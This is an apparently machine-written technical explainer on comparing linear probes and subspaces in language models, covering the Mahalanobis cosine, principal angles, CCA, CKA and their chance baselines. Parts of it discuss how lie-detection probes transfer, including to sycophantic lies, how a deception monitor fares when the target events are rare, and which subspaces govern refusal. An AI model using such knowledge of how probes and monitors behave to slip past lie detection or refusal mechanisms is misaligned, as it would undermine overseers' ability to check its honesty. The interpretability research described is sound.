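Probes transferred better in base models than in chat models. Probes trained on fictional, logical, empirical and definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 in the chat version of Llama-70B and 0.59 in that of Llama-8B. The probe directions for the two kinds of data were also more similar in the base models, so training the base models to be assistants seems to have moved the directions apart.

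Ying and colleagues also looked for directions that work for every kind of data. They trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first five directions were perpendicular to each other, and each had high accuracy on every kind of data. After removing the shared directions, they could still train a separate probe for each kind that worked well on that kind and was close to guessing on the others. A probe trained on one kind of data can therefore mix shared directions with ones specific to that kind, and how well it transfers depends on the mixture.

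### The Mahalanobis cosine is a correlation between scores

To compare a probe w₁ trained on A with a probe w₂ trained on B, Ying and colleagues used the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations in B. The two probes' scores on an activation x are w₁ · x and w₂ · x. Their covariance over B is w₁ᵀΣw₂, and their variances are w₁ᵀΣw₁ and w₂ᵀΣw₂. The formula is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on B. We can compute it by running both probes on the same texts and correlating the results, without calculating Σ. Rescaling the axes doesn't change the correlation, because probes converted to the new axes give the same scores.

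The Mahalanobis cosine can be very different from the plain cosine. Let w₁ = (1, 5) and w₂ = (1, −5), and suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 100 and 1. The plain cosine is (1 − 25)/26 = −0.92, which suggests that the probes are nearly opposite, but the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 25)/(100 + 25) = 0.6. The probes' weights differ only on the second coordinate, which varies much less than the first, so their scores usually rise and fall together.

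The result also depends on the dataset. If the variances were 1 and 100 instead, the Mahalanobis cosine would be (1 − 2,500)/(1 + 2,500), or almost −1. This matters because a probe trained on A can transfer to B even if one trained on B fails on A. A plain cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference.

Chance values are larger for the Mahalanobis cosine than for the plain cosine. If we draw two sets of probe weights at random, with all directions equally likely, the standard deviation of their Mahalanobis cosine is about 1/√D, where D is the effective dimension of B. For the truthfulness data, this standard deviation is at least 0.1.

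A high value doesn't mean that two probes respond to the same feature, either. Suppose each probe separates the class means by four within-class standard deviations, but their scores are uncorrelated within each class. If the classes are equal in size, the overall correlation is still 0.8, because both probes track the label. To find out whether they make the same errors, we need the correlation within each class.

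In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) train a separate linear readout for image classification on each brain or network. They then correlate the readouts' scores within each class, with a split-half correction for noise. The correlation was about 0.57 between two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between monkeys and 43 image models. Comparing scores also works when there are no shared coordinates, as with two brains or two models of different width.

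### Why the Mahalanobis cosine predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis cosine predicted the AUROC of transferred truthfulness probes almost perfectly, but they had no explanation. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, supplied one. Let δ be the difference between the class means in B and Σ_w the average covariance within the classes. The signal-to-noise ratio of a probe w on B is

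s = w · δ / √(wᵀΣ_w w)

which is the gap between the mean scores of the two classes, in within-class standard deviations. The theorem assumes that

- the two classes in B are equal in size;
- the probe's scores are normally distributed within each class;
- the reference probe trained on B is Fisher's discriminant, Σ_w⁻¹δ;
- Σ in the cosine is the total covariance of B, including the difference between the classes.

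The AUROC follows from subtracting the score of a random negative example from that of a random positive one. In units of the within-class standard deviation, the result is normally distributed with mean s and variance 2. The AUROC is the probability that it is positive:

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

For the cosine, let z be the signal-to-noise ratio of the reference probe, which is the highest that any linear probe can reach on B. The total covariance is Σ_w + δδᵀ/4. Substituting this into the definition gives

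cos_Σ = (s/z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

and as z grows, this approaches s/√(4 + s²).

A reference probe with a very large z separates the classes so well that its score is practically the label. The Mahalanobis cosine is then the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and B's true labels.

The AUROC and the cosine are both S-shaped functions of s that flatten out at similar rates, so a plot of AUROC against cosine is nearly a straight line, with a slope of 1/√π (about 0.56) in the middle.

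| Signal-to-noise ratio s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight line: 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The lowest AUROCs of the truthfulness probes were 0.55, on sycophantic lies, and 0.28, for the probe that mostly ranked true and false in reverse. These would correspond to Mahalanobis cosines of about 0.09 and −0.38.

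### How well does it work on real models?

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tested the prediction on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, the gender of a text's author or of people mentioned in it, and standard language tasks such as sentiment and topic classification. They used half of each target dataset to train the reference probe and estimate Σ, and the other half to measure AUROC. The table gives R², the share of the variation in AUROC explained by a linear fit.

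| Model and task | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The Mahalanobis R² was at least 0.93 in all eight conditions, including three other layers of the 70B model. The plain cosine barely predicted transfer in the language tasks.

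For the plain cosine on the truthfulness data, Ying and colleagues report an R² of 0.56 in the first paper, while the second gives 0.44 for the same model and layer. The first used five-fold cross-validation and the second a single split into halves, which may explain the gap. Both papers report an R² of 0.98 for the Mahalanobis cosine. The plain cosine was better at ranking than at predicting exact values, with a squared rank correlation of 0.75 in the first paper, compared with 0.95 for the Mahalanobis cosine.

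When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte divided each coordinate by its standard deviation but ignored the correlations between coordinates, R² fell to 0.44 for truthfulness and 0.002 for the language tasks. The correlations must therefore account for most of the improvement over the plain cosine.

### When the prediction fails

The straight line depends on the assumptions of the theorem, and Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tested what happens without them:

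- **Difference-of-means reference.** Using the difference of means in B instead of a trained probe lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.79. This direction can be far from Fisher's discriminant, so its scores may follow the label much less closely.
- **Within-class covariance.** Replacing the total covariance with Σ_w lowered R² to 0.83. The cosine is then exactly s/z, which doesn't flatten out as the AUROC does.
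- **Classes that overlap heavily.** In simulations where even the best probe had a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 or less, each dataset had its own slope, and a single line for all of them had an R² of 0.67.
- **Unequal classes.** The slope gets steeper as one class becomes rarer. In simulations where the rarer class made up between 50% and 0.4% of the data, R² fell to 0.84. This would matter for a monitor looking for rare events such as deception.

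Non-normal scores did little harm in simulations. The tests cover only yes-or-no concepts in the residual stream of language models.

The classes didn't overlap heavily in the real data, where z was above 20 for every dataset. But these values probably overstate how well the reference probes would separate new texts, because z was calculated on the same texts used to fit the reference. Each half had fewer texts than the activations had dimensions, so a probe can separate those texts almost perfectly even if the concept is weak. The reference probe's scores then nearly reproduce its training labels, and the Mahalanobis cosine is close to a direct measurement of how well the transferred probe predicts those labels, which makes the high R² less surprising.

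The method also has limited practical use, because training the reference probe requires labelled examples from B, and anyone who has those can apply the old probe to them and compute its AUROC directly. The theorem is more useful for explaining why plain cosines between probes predict transfer so poorly. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest finding the reference direction with an unsupervised method, which would remove the need for labels, but they haven't tested this.

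You can compare two existing probes on a new kind of text without labels by computing the correlation between their scores. If the correlation is close to 1, the probes will rank the new texts in nearly the same order and have similar AUROCs, but both probes could be wrong.

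## How are concepts that occupy several dimensions compared?

Some concepts need more than one direction. For example, language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which spans a plane. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) recovered such circles for weekdays, months and hours from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Two researchers who each look for "the weekday direction" could pick any two vectors in the same plane. If one picks (1, 0, 0) and the other (0, 1, 0), the cosine is 0, although both have found part of the same structure. If both directions are chosen uniformly at random within the plane, the absolute value of the cosine averages about 0.64. To tell whether the concept has moved, we have to compare the planes.

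### Principal angles

A subspace consists of all the weighted sums of a set of vectors, such as a line or plane through the origin. Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. For the second, we search again among vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and we continue until the smaller subspace has no directions left. Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, give this definition along with a shortcut that avoids the search:

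1. Find an orthonormal basis for each subspace, which is a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1, and write the two bases as the columns of U and V.
2. Compute UᵀV, which contains the cosine between every column of U and every column of V.
3. Compute the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of this matrix. The principal angles are θᵢ = arccos σᵢ.

The shortcut works because every unit vector in the first subspace has the form Ua and every unit vector in the second has the form Vb, where a and b have length 1. Their cosine is aᵀ(UᵀV)b, and its maximum over all a and b is the largest singular value of UᵀV. Changing the sign or order of the basis vectors, or choosing any other orthonormal basis for the same subspace, only rotates or reflects UᵀV, so the singular values stay the same.

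Rounding can push a singular value slightly above 1, where the arccosine is undefined, so *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) clips the values to the range from 0 to 1 before taking it. Also, if we build a subspace from two nearly parallel probes, the second basis vector is the small difference between them, which may be mostly noise.

For a worked example, let the first plane contain the first two axes of three-dimensional space, so U has the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Let V have the columns (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) and (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Then

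UᵀV = [0.8, −0.6; 0.36, 0.48]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The singular values are 1 and 0.6, so the principal angles are 0° and 53°. None of the four individual cosines shows that the planes have a line in common.

The angle of 0° was inevitable because any two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space share a line, as a wall and a floor do. In general, two subspaces of a d-dimensional space, with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, share at least k₁ + k₂ − d dimensions if this number is positive.

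### What each summary hides

Papers usually reduce the list of angles to a single number. The most common choice is the mean squared cosine, also called the projector overlap:

overlap = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / k

The mean squared cosine of the principal angles equals the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV divided by k, so we can compute it without the singular values. In the example it is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. A random vector from one subspace keeps this share of its squared length, on average, when projected onto the other. The table compares four summaries for three hypothetical pairs of four-dimensional subspaces.

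| Cosines of the principal angles | Smallest angle | Largest angle | Mean cosine | Mean squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0° | 90° | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 60° | 60° | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0° | 90° | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The smallest and largest principal angles can be the same whether two subspaces share one direction or three. The mean squared cosine can be the same whether the subspaces share one direction or none. Listing all k principal angles avoids both problems and takes little space when k is small.

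Different papers may also use different scales. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) measures stability as one minus the mean sine of the angles. If every angle is 60°, that score is 0.13, while the mean cosine is 0.5 and the overlap is 0.25.

### Subspaces of unequal size

The number of principal angles between two subspaces equals the dimension of the smaller one. A line inside a plane therefore forms a single angle of 0° with it, and averaging over the angles gives a perfect score even though the subspaces differ. Fang and colleagues instead divide the sum of squared cosines by √(k₁k₂), where k₁ and k₂ are the dimensions of the two subspaces. This gives 0.71 for the line and the plane.

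One concept's subspace can lie inside another's because of the labels alone. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied 108 concepts involved in adding and multiplying two-digit numbers, such as carries and final digits. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the units digits, 21, determines the final digit, 1. The mean activation for answers ending in 1 is therefore a weighted average of the means for the products 1, 21 and 81. Apart from any directions that the analysis discards as noise, the final-digit subspace lies inside the subspace for the product, whatever the model computes. Kumar and colleagues therefore removed related concepts before attributing a geometric shape to a concept. They classified 81% of the 1,330 cases they tested this way as inherited from related concepts.

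Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) also compare a line with a plane in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*. They gave Llama-3-8B descriptions from five domains: spatial layouts (such as a ball below a shirt), the order of variables, family trees, metro maps and social interactions. For each domain, they trained a linear map that places items so that the distance between two items reflects how closely they are connected and the direction reflects the type of relation. They then converted the relation directions back into activation space and compared the subspaces these directions span.

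Most domains hardly overlapped. The clear exception was spatial layout and variable order, whose overlap Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute to superposition, the use of the same directions for several features. Alternatively, the model may represent "greater than" and "above" similarly because both describe an order. Variable order has only one type of relation, so its subspace is a line, while the two spatial relations span a plane. The score measures how much of the line lies in the plane, so it can't show whether the line aligns with left–right or above–below.

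### Overlap expected by chance

To find the overlap of two random k-dimensional subspaces, we can rotate the space until the first one contains the first k axes. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector average 1/d each, so the vector has on average k/d of its squared length in the first subspace. This holds for every basis vector of the second subspace, so

expected overlap = k/d

For k = 16 and d = 4,096, this is 0.004. The value varies little between random pairs, with a standard deviation of about √2/d, or 0.0003.

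The largest cosine expected by chance is much higher, because it comes from the best-matching pair of directions. The entries of UᵀV behave like independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 1/√d, and the largest singular value of such a matrix is about 2√(k/d), although this formula slightly overestimates the cosine when k is small. For the same k and d, it gives 0.125, or an angle of about 83°. Chance alone could produce a largest cosine of 0.12, while an overlap of 0.12 would be thirty times the chance value.

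If we average over the angles, the chance overlap between subspaces of unequal dimension is the larger dimension divided by d. For the line and plane in Llama-3-8B, that is 2/4,096, or 0.0005. The linear maps had 512 dimensions by default, so comparing the full maps would have raised the chance overlap to 0.125. Fang and colleagues compared larger subspaces, made up of the directions that a model hardly uses when reasoning. In one layer of Qwen2.5-3B, these directions spanned 1,378 of 2,048 dimensions. Two random subspaces of that size share at least 708 dimensions and have an overlap of 0.67.

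The relevant d is the dimension of the space the researchers searched for the subspaces. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compares a model's internal signal of whether its answer is correct with its stated confidence. Probes for the two had a cosine below 0.04, but each concept could have further directions that a single probe misses. Miao and Ungar therefore trained a probe, removed its direction and trained another, repeating this until they had ten directions per concept.

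Miao and Ungar reduced the activations to 200 dimensions and found mean principal angles between 76.0° and 79.6°, depending on the layer. Random subspaces of the full model would average 87° to 88°, but random pairs in the reduced space averaged 79.1°, with a spread of 0.8°, so most of the apparent overlap was chance. The lowest angle, 76.0°, is still below the random average by almost four times the spread, which suggests a small real overlap in some layers.

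They also tested the separation without using angles. After they removed all ten correctness directions, a new probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. When they removed the stated-confidence directions instead, a new probe for correctness kept 72% to 96%.

Random subspaces are a weak baseline for the same reason as random vectors. If the variance of the activations is spread evenly over D directions, the chance overlap between two k-dimensional subspaces is k/D. Reblitz-Richardson found an effective dimension of 10 at the token just before the answer in Llama-3.1-8B. With that dimension, two unrelated planes would have an overlap of about 0.2 rather than 0.0005.

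### Choosing the number of dimensions

Suppose two contexts share exactly four directions of a concept. With k = 1, the two analyses may return perpendicular vectors from the shared subspace, giving an overlap of 0. With k = 4, the overlap is 1. With k = 16, each subspace includes twelve extra directions, and the overlap falls to about 0.25. Plotting overlap against k, along with the values expected by chance, is therefore more informative than reporting a score for one k.

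Kumar and colleagues chose k by shuffling the labels 1,000 times and keeping only directions along which the concept's mean activations differed more than in 99% of the shuffles. This left a median of nine dimensions. They then compared the smallest principal angle for each pair of concepts with those for 1,000 pairs of random subspaces of the same sizes, and counted the concepts as overlapping if their angle was more than 10° below the fifth percentile of the random angles. Between 78% and 91% of pairs met this criterion. For two nine-dimensional subspaces, the threshold is about 74°, so one pair of directions with a cosine of 0.27 is enough. The result shows that most pairs of concepts have some direction in common, which is unsurprising when so many concepts are functions of the same digits, but it doesn't show that their subspaces mostly coincide.

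Feucht and colleagues chose k differently because they used interventions to find their subspaces. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month is six months after August, and also gave it ordinary additions. For each task, they trained a set of k perpendicular directions so that copying only the part of the activation along those directions from one prompt to another would change the answer in a predicted way. For example, copying the month from a question about October into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. They tried up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition. The largest k usually worked best, but surplus dimensions do little harm to such an intervention, so the best k isn't necessarily the number of dimensions the concept occupies.

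One study trained subspaces separately for each task and compared them by the mean cosine of their principal angles. In layers 16 to 20, the subspaces for the answer overlapped much more across tasks than 1,000 random pairs of 16-dimensional subspaces did. Random pairs of the sizes used have a mean cosine of only about 0.04 to 0.06. However, training started from directions within the principal components that held at least 90% of the variance, so subspaces for unrelated tasks would probably also have exceeded the random baseline. A subspace trained the same way on an unrelated task would be a better comparison.

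The interventions between tasks are stronger evidence. At layer 18, Feucht and colleagues copied activations from the addition 6 + 8 into questions about months, using the combined subspace of both tasks. The model then tended to answer February, the fourteenth month if we keep counting past December. Across the three calendar and clock tasks, such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. Copying activations from "six months after August" into an addition made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. More than 60% of the transfers from months produced the predicted sum or that sum plus 100.

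The model therefore seems to compute an ordinary sum first and convert it to a month later. The circles mentioned earlier appear where the model reads the name of the month or weekday, but at the last token Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find them until layers 22 to 25. Comparing only the circular planes would not have revealed the subspace that the tasks share.

### The method can matter more than the data

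Principal components, probes and trained interventions can find different subspaces in the same data, just as different estimators can give different single directions.

In *Fisher-IRG*, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) measured how much this matters for 16-dimensional subspaces in seven language models. They used sentences with paraphrases and with variants that changed the meaning. One method selected directions in which activations moved more when the meaning changed than when only the wording did. The other selected directions to which the model's predictions were more sensitive among the meaning-changing variants than among the paraphrases.

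Tanvir and Zhong report a projection distance, which equals √(1 − overlap). The distance between the two methods' results was 0.993 to 0.998, so the overlap was only 0.004 to 0.014, close to chance. When they repeated either method on a separate sample, the two results overlapped by about 0.74 or more. A comparison between layers or models is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers used the same method throughout.

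### Unstable axes and stable subspaces

The individual principal components of a concept can change from sample to sample while the subspace they span stays the same. Let λᵢ be the variance along axis i and let E be the error in the estimated covariance matrix. To a first approximation, axis i tilts towards axis j by

tilt ≈ Eᵢⱼ / (λᵢ − λⱼ), where Eᵢⱼ has a standard deviation of about √(λᵢλⱼ/n)

and n is the number of examples. Suppose n is 100 and the three largest variances are 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0. The formula gives a tilt of about 5 radians between the first two axes, which just means that their orientation is arbitrary. But the second axis tilts towards the third by only about 3°, so the plane of the first two is stable.

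If the variances along the first three axes are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, the second and third axes can swap order between samples. The planes spanned by the first two axes in each sample may then share only the first axis, with an overlap of 0.5. A subspace of k dimensions is stable when there is a large gap between the variances of axes k and k + 1, so it helps to look for such a gap before choosing k. Resampling the data then shows how stable the subspace is.

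Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* to find out why suppressing one behaviour in a model often changes others. Starting from a few examples, they had ChatGPT and Gemini generate 100 requests in each of five categories that a model might refuse, such as copyright violations and scams, and used 60 per category to find the subspaces. Each request appeared in two prompts, one urging the model to comply and the other telling it to follow safety policies strictly. They subtracted one prompt's last-token activation from the other's and centered the differences. They then removed two directions that tracked the decision to refuse across all categories, and used the top two principal components as each category's plane. Because the differences were centered, this plane describes how they vary between requests and need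 not contain the difference-of-means direction.

| Model | Overlap between categories | Overlap of one category with itself after resampling | Random planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.0005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.0006 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.0005 |

Sharma and colleagues describe the planes as highly reproducible because the overlap after resampling was at least 700 times the random value. But in Llama and Mistral, two estimates of one category's plane agreed hardly better than the planes of two different categories. We would expect this if all five categories had the same plane and the estimates differed only because of noise. Only the Gemma results suggest that the categories differ.

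The comparison is rough because the between-category figures are averages over the last 12 layers, while the resampling used one layer. Sharma and colleagues also re-estimated the two refusal directions in every resample, which lowers the agreement, but the resamples share many requests, which raises it.

Their interventions show that the planes affect the model's preference for refusing. In Llama, removing one category's plane changed this preference by 4.1 in log-probability for that category and by 3.7 for the others, while removing a random plane changed it by 0.013. Pairs of categories with a higher overlap tended to affect each other more, but the rank correlation was only 0.46 in Llama, 0.31 in Mistral and 0.16 in Gemma. One possible reason is that the interventions used planes computed before the refusal directions were removed, so the overlap scores describe somewhat different planes.

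Reference groups can also make an overlap easier to interpret. Park, Lee and Shim (2026) tested whether seven categories of unsafe content, including violence and self-harm, share a subspace in the text encoders of image generators in *Keep It CALM*. They compared the principal angles between these categories with those between unrelated harmless categories and between groups of dog breeds. The unsafe categories were about as far apart as the unrelated ones, whereas the groups of dog breeds were closer together. They also estimated each category's subspace from two separate lists of terms. The two estimates were far apart when the lists were short and moved closer as the lists grew, at the same rate for unsafe and harmless categories. A filter that removes one "unsafe" subspace would therefore depend heavily on which terms its developers listed.

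## What do CCA and CKA measure, and when are their scores inflated?

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare whole layers, whereas cosines and principal angles compare directions or subspaces that researchers have already chosen. CCA and CKA need no concept labels, and they work even if the layers have different widths or belong to different models. Both can give high scores to unrelated layers when there are too few inputs.

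Both methods compare the activations of two layers on the same n inputs. We stack each layer's activations as rows of a matrix, giving X with d₁ columns and Y with d₂ columns, where row i of both matrices must come from the same input. We then subtract each column's mean.

Here is a small example with four sentences. The first layer represents language and truth, and the second represents language and formality.

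| Sentence | X: language, truth | Y: language, formality |
|---|---|---|
| English, true, formal | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| English, false, informal | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| French, true, informal | −3, 1 | −3, −1 |
| French, false, formal | −3, −1 | −3, 1 |

### CCA: principal angles between columns

Each column of X contains one number for each of the n inputs, so it is a vector in n-dimensional space. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines a layer as the subspace that its columns span. A linear readout w gives the inputs the scores Xw, a weighted sum of the columns, so the subspace contains every set of scores that a linear readout of the layer could produce.

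CCA finds the readout of X and the readout of Y whose scores correlate most strongly. It then repeats this, using only readouts whose scores are uncorrelated with those already found, until the smaller layer has none left. Because the columns have a mean of zero, the correlation between two sets of scores is also their cosine. The correlations of these pairs, called the canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, are therefore the cosines of the principal angles between the two column spaces.

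In the example, both layers have a readout for language, so ρ₁ = 1. Truth and formality are uncorrelated over the four sentences, so ρ₂ = 0. Papers usually report the mean of the correlations or the mean of their squares, which are both 0.5 here.

Language accounts for 90% of the variance in each layer, but CCA would give the same result if it accounted for 10%. Two variants take variance into account:

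- **SVCCA**, from Raghu and colleagues, first reduces each layer to the principal components that hold 99% of its variance, then averages the canonical correlations. In the example it keeps everything and gives 0.5. With a threshold of 90% it would keep only language and give 1.
- **PWCCA** (projection-weighted CCA) comes from Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. It replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. The weight of ρᵢ is Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|, where hᵢ contains the scores of X's i-th canonical readout, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is column j of X. The weights here are 6 for language and 2 for truth, so PWCCA is 6/8 = 0.75. The weights come only from X, so exchanging the two layers can change the score.

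When Morcos and colleagues compared a layer during training with its final state, many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They concluded that these correlations belonged to parts of the layer that the network didn't need, which gave them a reason to distrust the plain mean.

### CKA and RSA: comparing tables of similarities

The usual form, linear CKA, is

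CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example, YᵀX has a single nonzero entry, 36, for language. XᵀX and YᵀY both have 36 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. CKA is therefore 36² / (36² + 4²) = 1,296/1,312, or 0.99.

We can get the same number from the similarities between inputs. Let K = XXᵀ be the n × n table of dot products between the activations of every pair of inputs at the first layer, and let L = YYᵀ be the same table for the second layer. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between these two tables after centering. In the example, the first row of K is (10, 8, −8, −10) and the first row of L is (10, 8, −10, −8). If we write each table as one long vector, the cosine between the two vectors is 0.99.

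Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), who introduced CKA to this field in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show how it relates to CCA. Let uᵢ be the scores of the inputs on the i-th principal component of X, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be proportional to that component's variance. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

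Without the weights λ and μ, the double sum would be the sum of the squared canonical correlations. The weights make CKA count agreement between large components far more than agreement between small ones. The next table shows the example when language varies by ±1 and the other two properties vary by ±3.

| Score | Language large, others small | Language small, others large |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.50 | 0.50 |
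| SVCCA (99% of variance) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is an older method from neuroscience. For each of two layers, it computes a table of dissimilarities between all pairs of inputs, then correlates the entries above the diagonal in one table with those in the other. Researchers commonly measure dissimilarity as one minus the correlation between two inputs' activations, and compare the tables by rank correlation.

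RSA gives exactly linear CKA if we fill the tables with squared Euclidean distances, center their rows and columns, and take the cosine between them. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) mentions that CKA is also equivalent to a form of RSA that whitens the dissimilarities. But the choice of correlation can change the score a lot. With Euclidean distances and a rank correlation, RSA gives only 0.5 for the original example, because ranking keeps only the order of the distances, so the small difference between 6 and 6.3 counts as much as the large one between 2 and 6.

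### What each score ignores

A similarity score can't detect a change that doesn't affect it. The table follows the invariances listed by Kornblith and colleagues and in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues.

| Score | Any invertible linear map | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
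| SVCCA | Ignores only if the same subspace survives the variance cutoff | Ignores | Ignores |
| PWCCA | Detects | Detects | Ignores |
| Linear CKA | Detects | Ignores | Ignores |
| RSA, Euclidean distance and rank correlation | Detects | Ignores | Ignores |
| RSA, correlation distance | Detects | Detects | Ignores |

The argument for CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps is that the next layer can often undo them, although normalisation restricts this in transformers. Kornblith and colleagues object that such maps affect training, because gradient descent learns first along the directions of greatest variance. They also found that networks trained from different random starting points have similar large principal components, which suggests that the scale of a direction carries information.

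"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the scores on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. This held 99.3% of the time with CKA, 11.1% with PWCCA, 9.9% and 15.1% with the two versions of SVCCA, and 1.4% and 10.6% with the two versions of CCA. Guessing would give about 10%.

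This is strong evidence for CKA in that setting, but it doesn't carry over fully to language models. In the same paper's test on transformers, every score did better than guessing, and mean squared CCA was among the best. CCA fails when a layer has more coordinates than there are training images, as many layers of image networks do. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a broader benchmark of six tests for 24 similarity measures. One test checks whether similarity falls as layers get farther apart, and another checks whether a measure can tell networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on random ones.

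### Why CCA breaks down with few inputs

Suppose we run 20 prompts through a model with 4,096 coordinates per layer. A readout has 4,096 weights and only 20 scores to match, so it can almost always produce any 20 numbers, up to an added constant. Every readout of one layer then has a perfect match in the other, whatever the layers represent. Kornblith and colleagues prove that this problem affects any score that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps. Such a score is the same for any two layers that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, provided the inputs' activations are linearly independent within each layer.

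The problem starts well before that point. After centering, the columns lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. By the rule for intersecting subspaces, two d-dimensional column spaces share at least 2d − (n − 1) dimensions. With d = 4,096 and 6,000 inputs, at least 2,193 canonical correlations are therefore exactly 1. The expected overlap of random subspaces gives the chance level of the mean squared correlation:

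chance level of mean squared CCA = d / (n − 1)

This is 0.68 for 6,000 inputs, and we would need about 82,000 to bring it below 0.05. An uneven spread of variance doesn't lower it, because CCA weights every direction equally, however little the activations vary along it.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) report in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, for unrelated random data, mean CCA peaks when d is about equal to n and then falls in proportion to n/d. This seems to contradict the previous point, but the denominator probably explains the fall. There can be at most n − 1 nonzero canonical correlations, but the usual formula divides their sum by the width. With 1,000 inputs and a width of 4,000, there are 999 correlations of 1 and 3,001 of 0, so the mean is about 0.25. Dividing by 999 instead would give a mean of 1. Either way, the mean depends only on n and d, so the lower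 value doesn't mean that CCA has become informative again.

PWCCA stays close to 1 once d exceeds n, because its weights cover only the nonzero correlations. SVCCA is much less sensitive to width in the same experiments, because it first reduces the data to a small subspace. How much this helps depends on how many components it keeps. If explaining 99% of the variance takes 500 components and we have 1,000 inputs, the mean squared correlation between unrelated layers is still about 0.5.

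### Why CKA rises with width

CKA has a different weakness, caused by the diagonals of K and L. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of an activation, so it is positive whatever the input means. If both layers have d independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, the diagonal entries are about d, while the off-diagonal entries vary around zero with a standard deviation of √d.

When we multiply the entries of two unrelated tables and add up the products, the off-diagonal ones cancel but the n diagonal ones contribute about nd². The squared length of each table is about nd² + n²d. Dividing gives d/(d + n). Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a slightly more accurate formula, which for equal widths becomes

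chance level of CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

The CKA of two unrelated layers is about d/n when the number of inputs, n, is much larger than the number of dimensions, d. As d grows, CKA approaches 1 because the activations in each layer become nearly equal in length and nearly perpendicular to each other, so both layers' tables of inner products between inputs are close to a multiple of the identity matrix. For d = 4,096, two unrelated layers would have a CKA of 0.98 with 100 inputs, 0.80 with 1,000 and 0.04 with 100,000.

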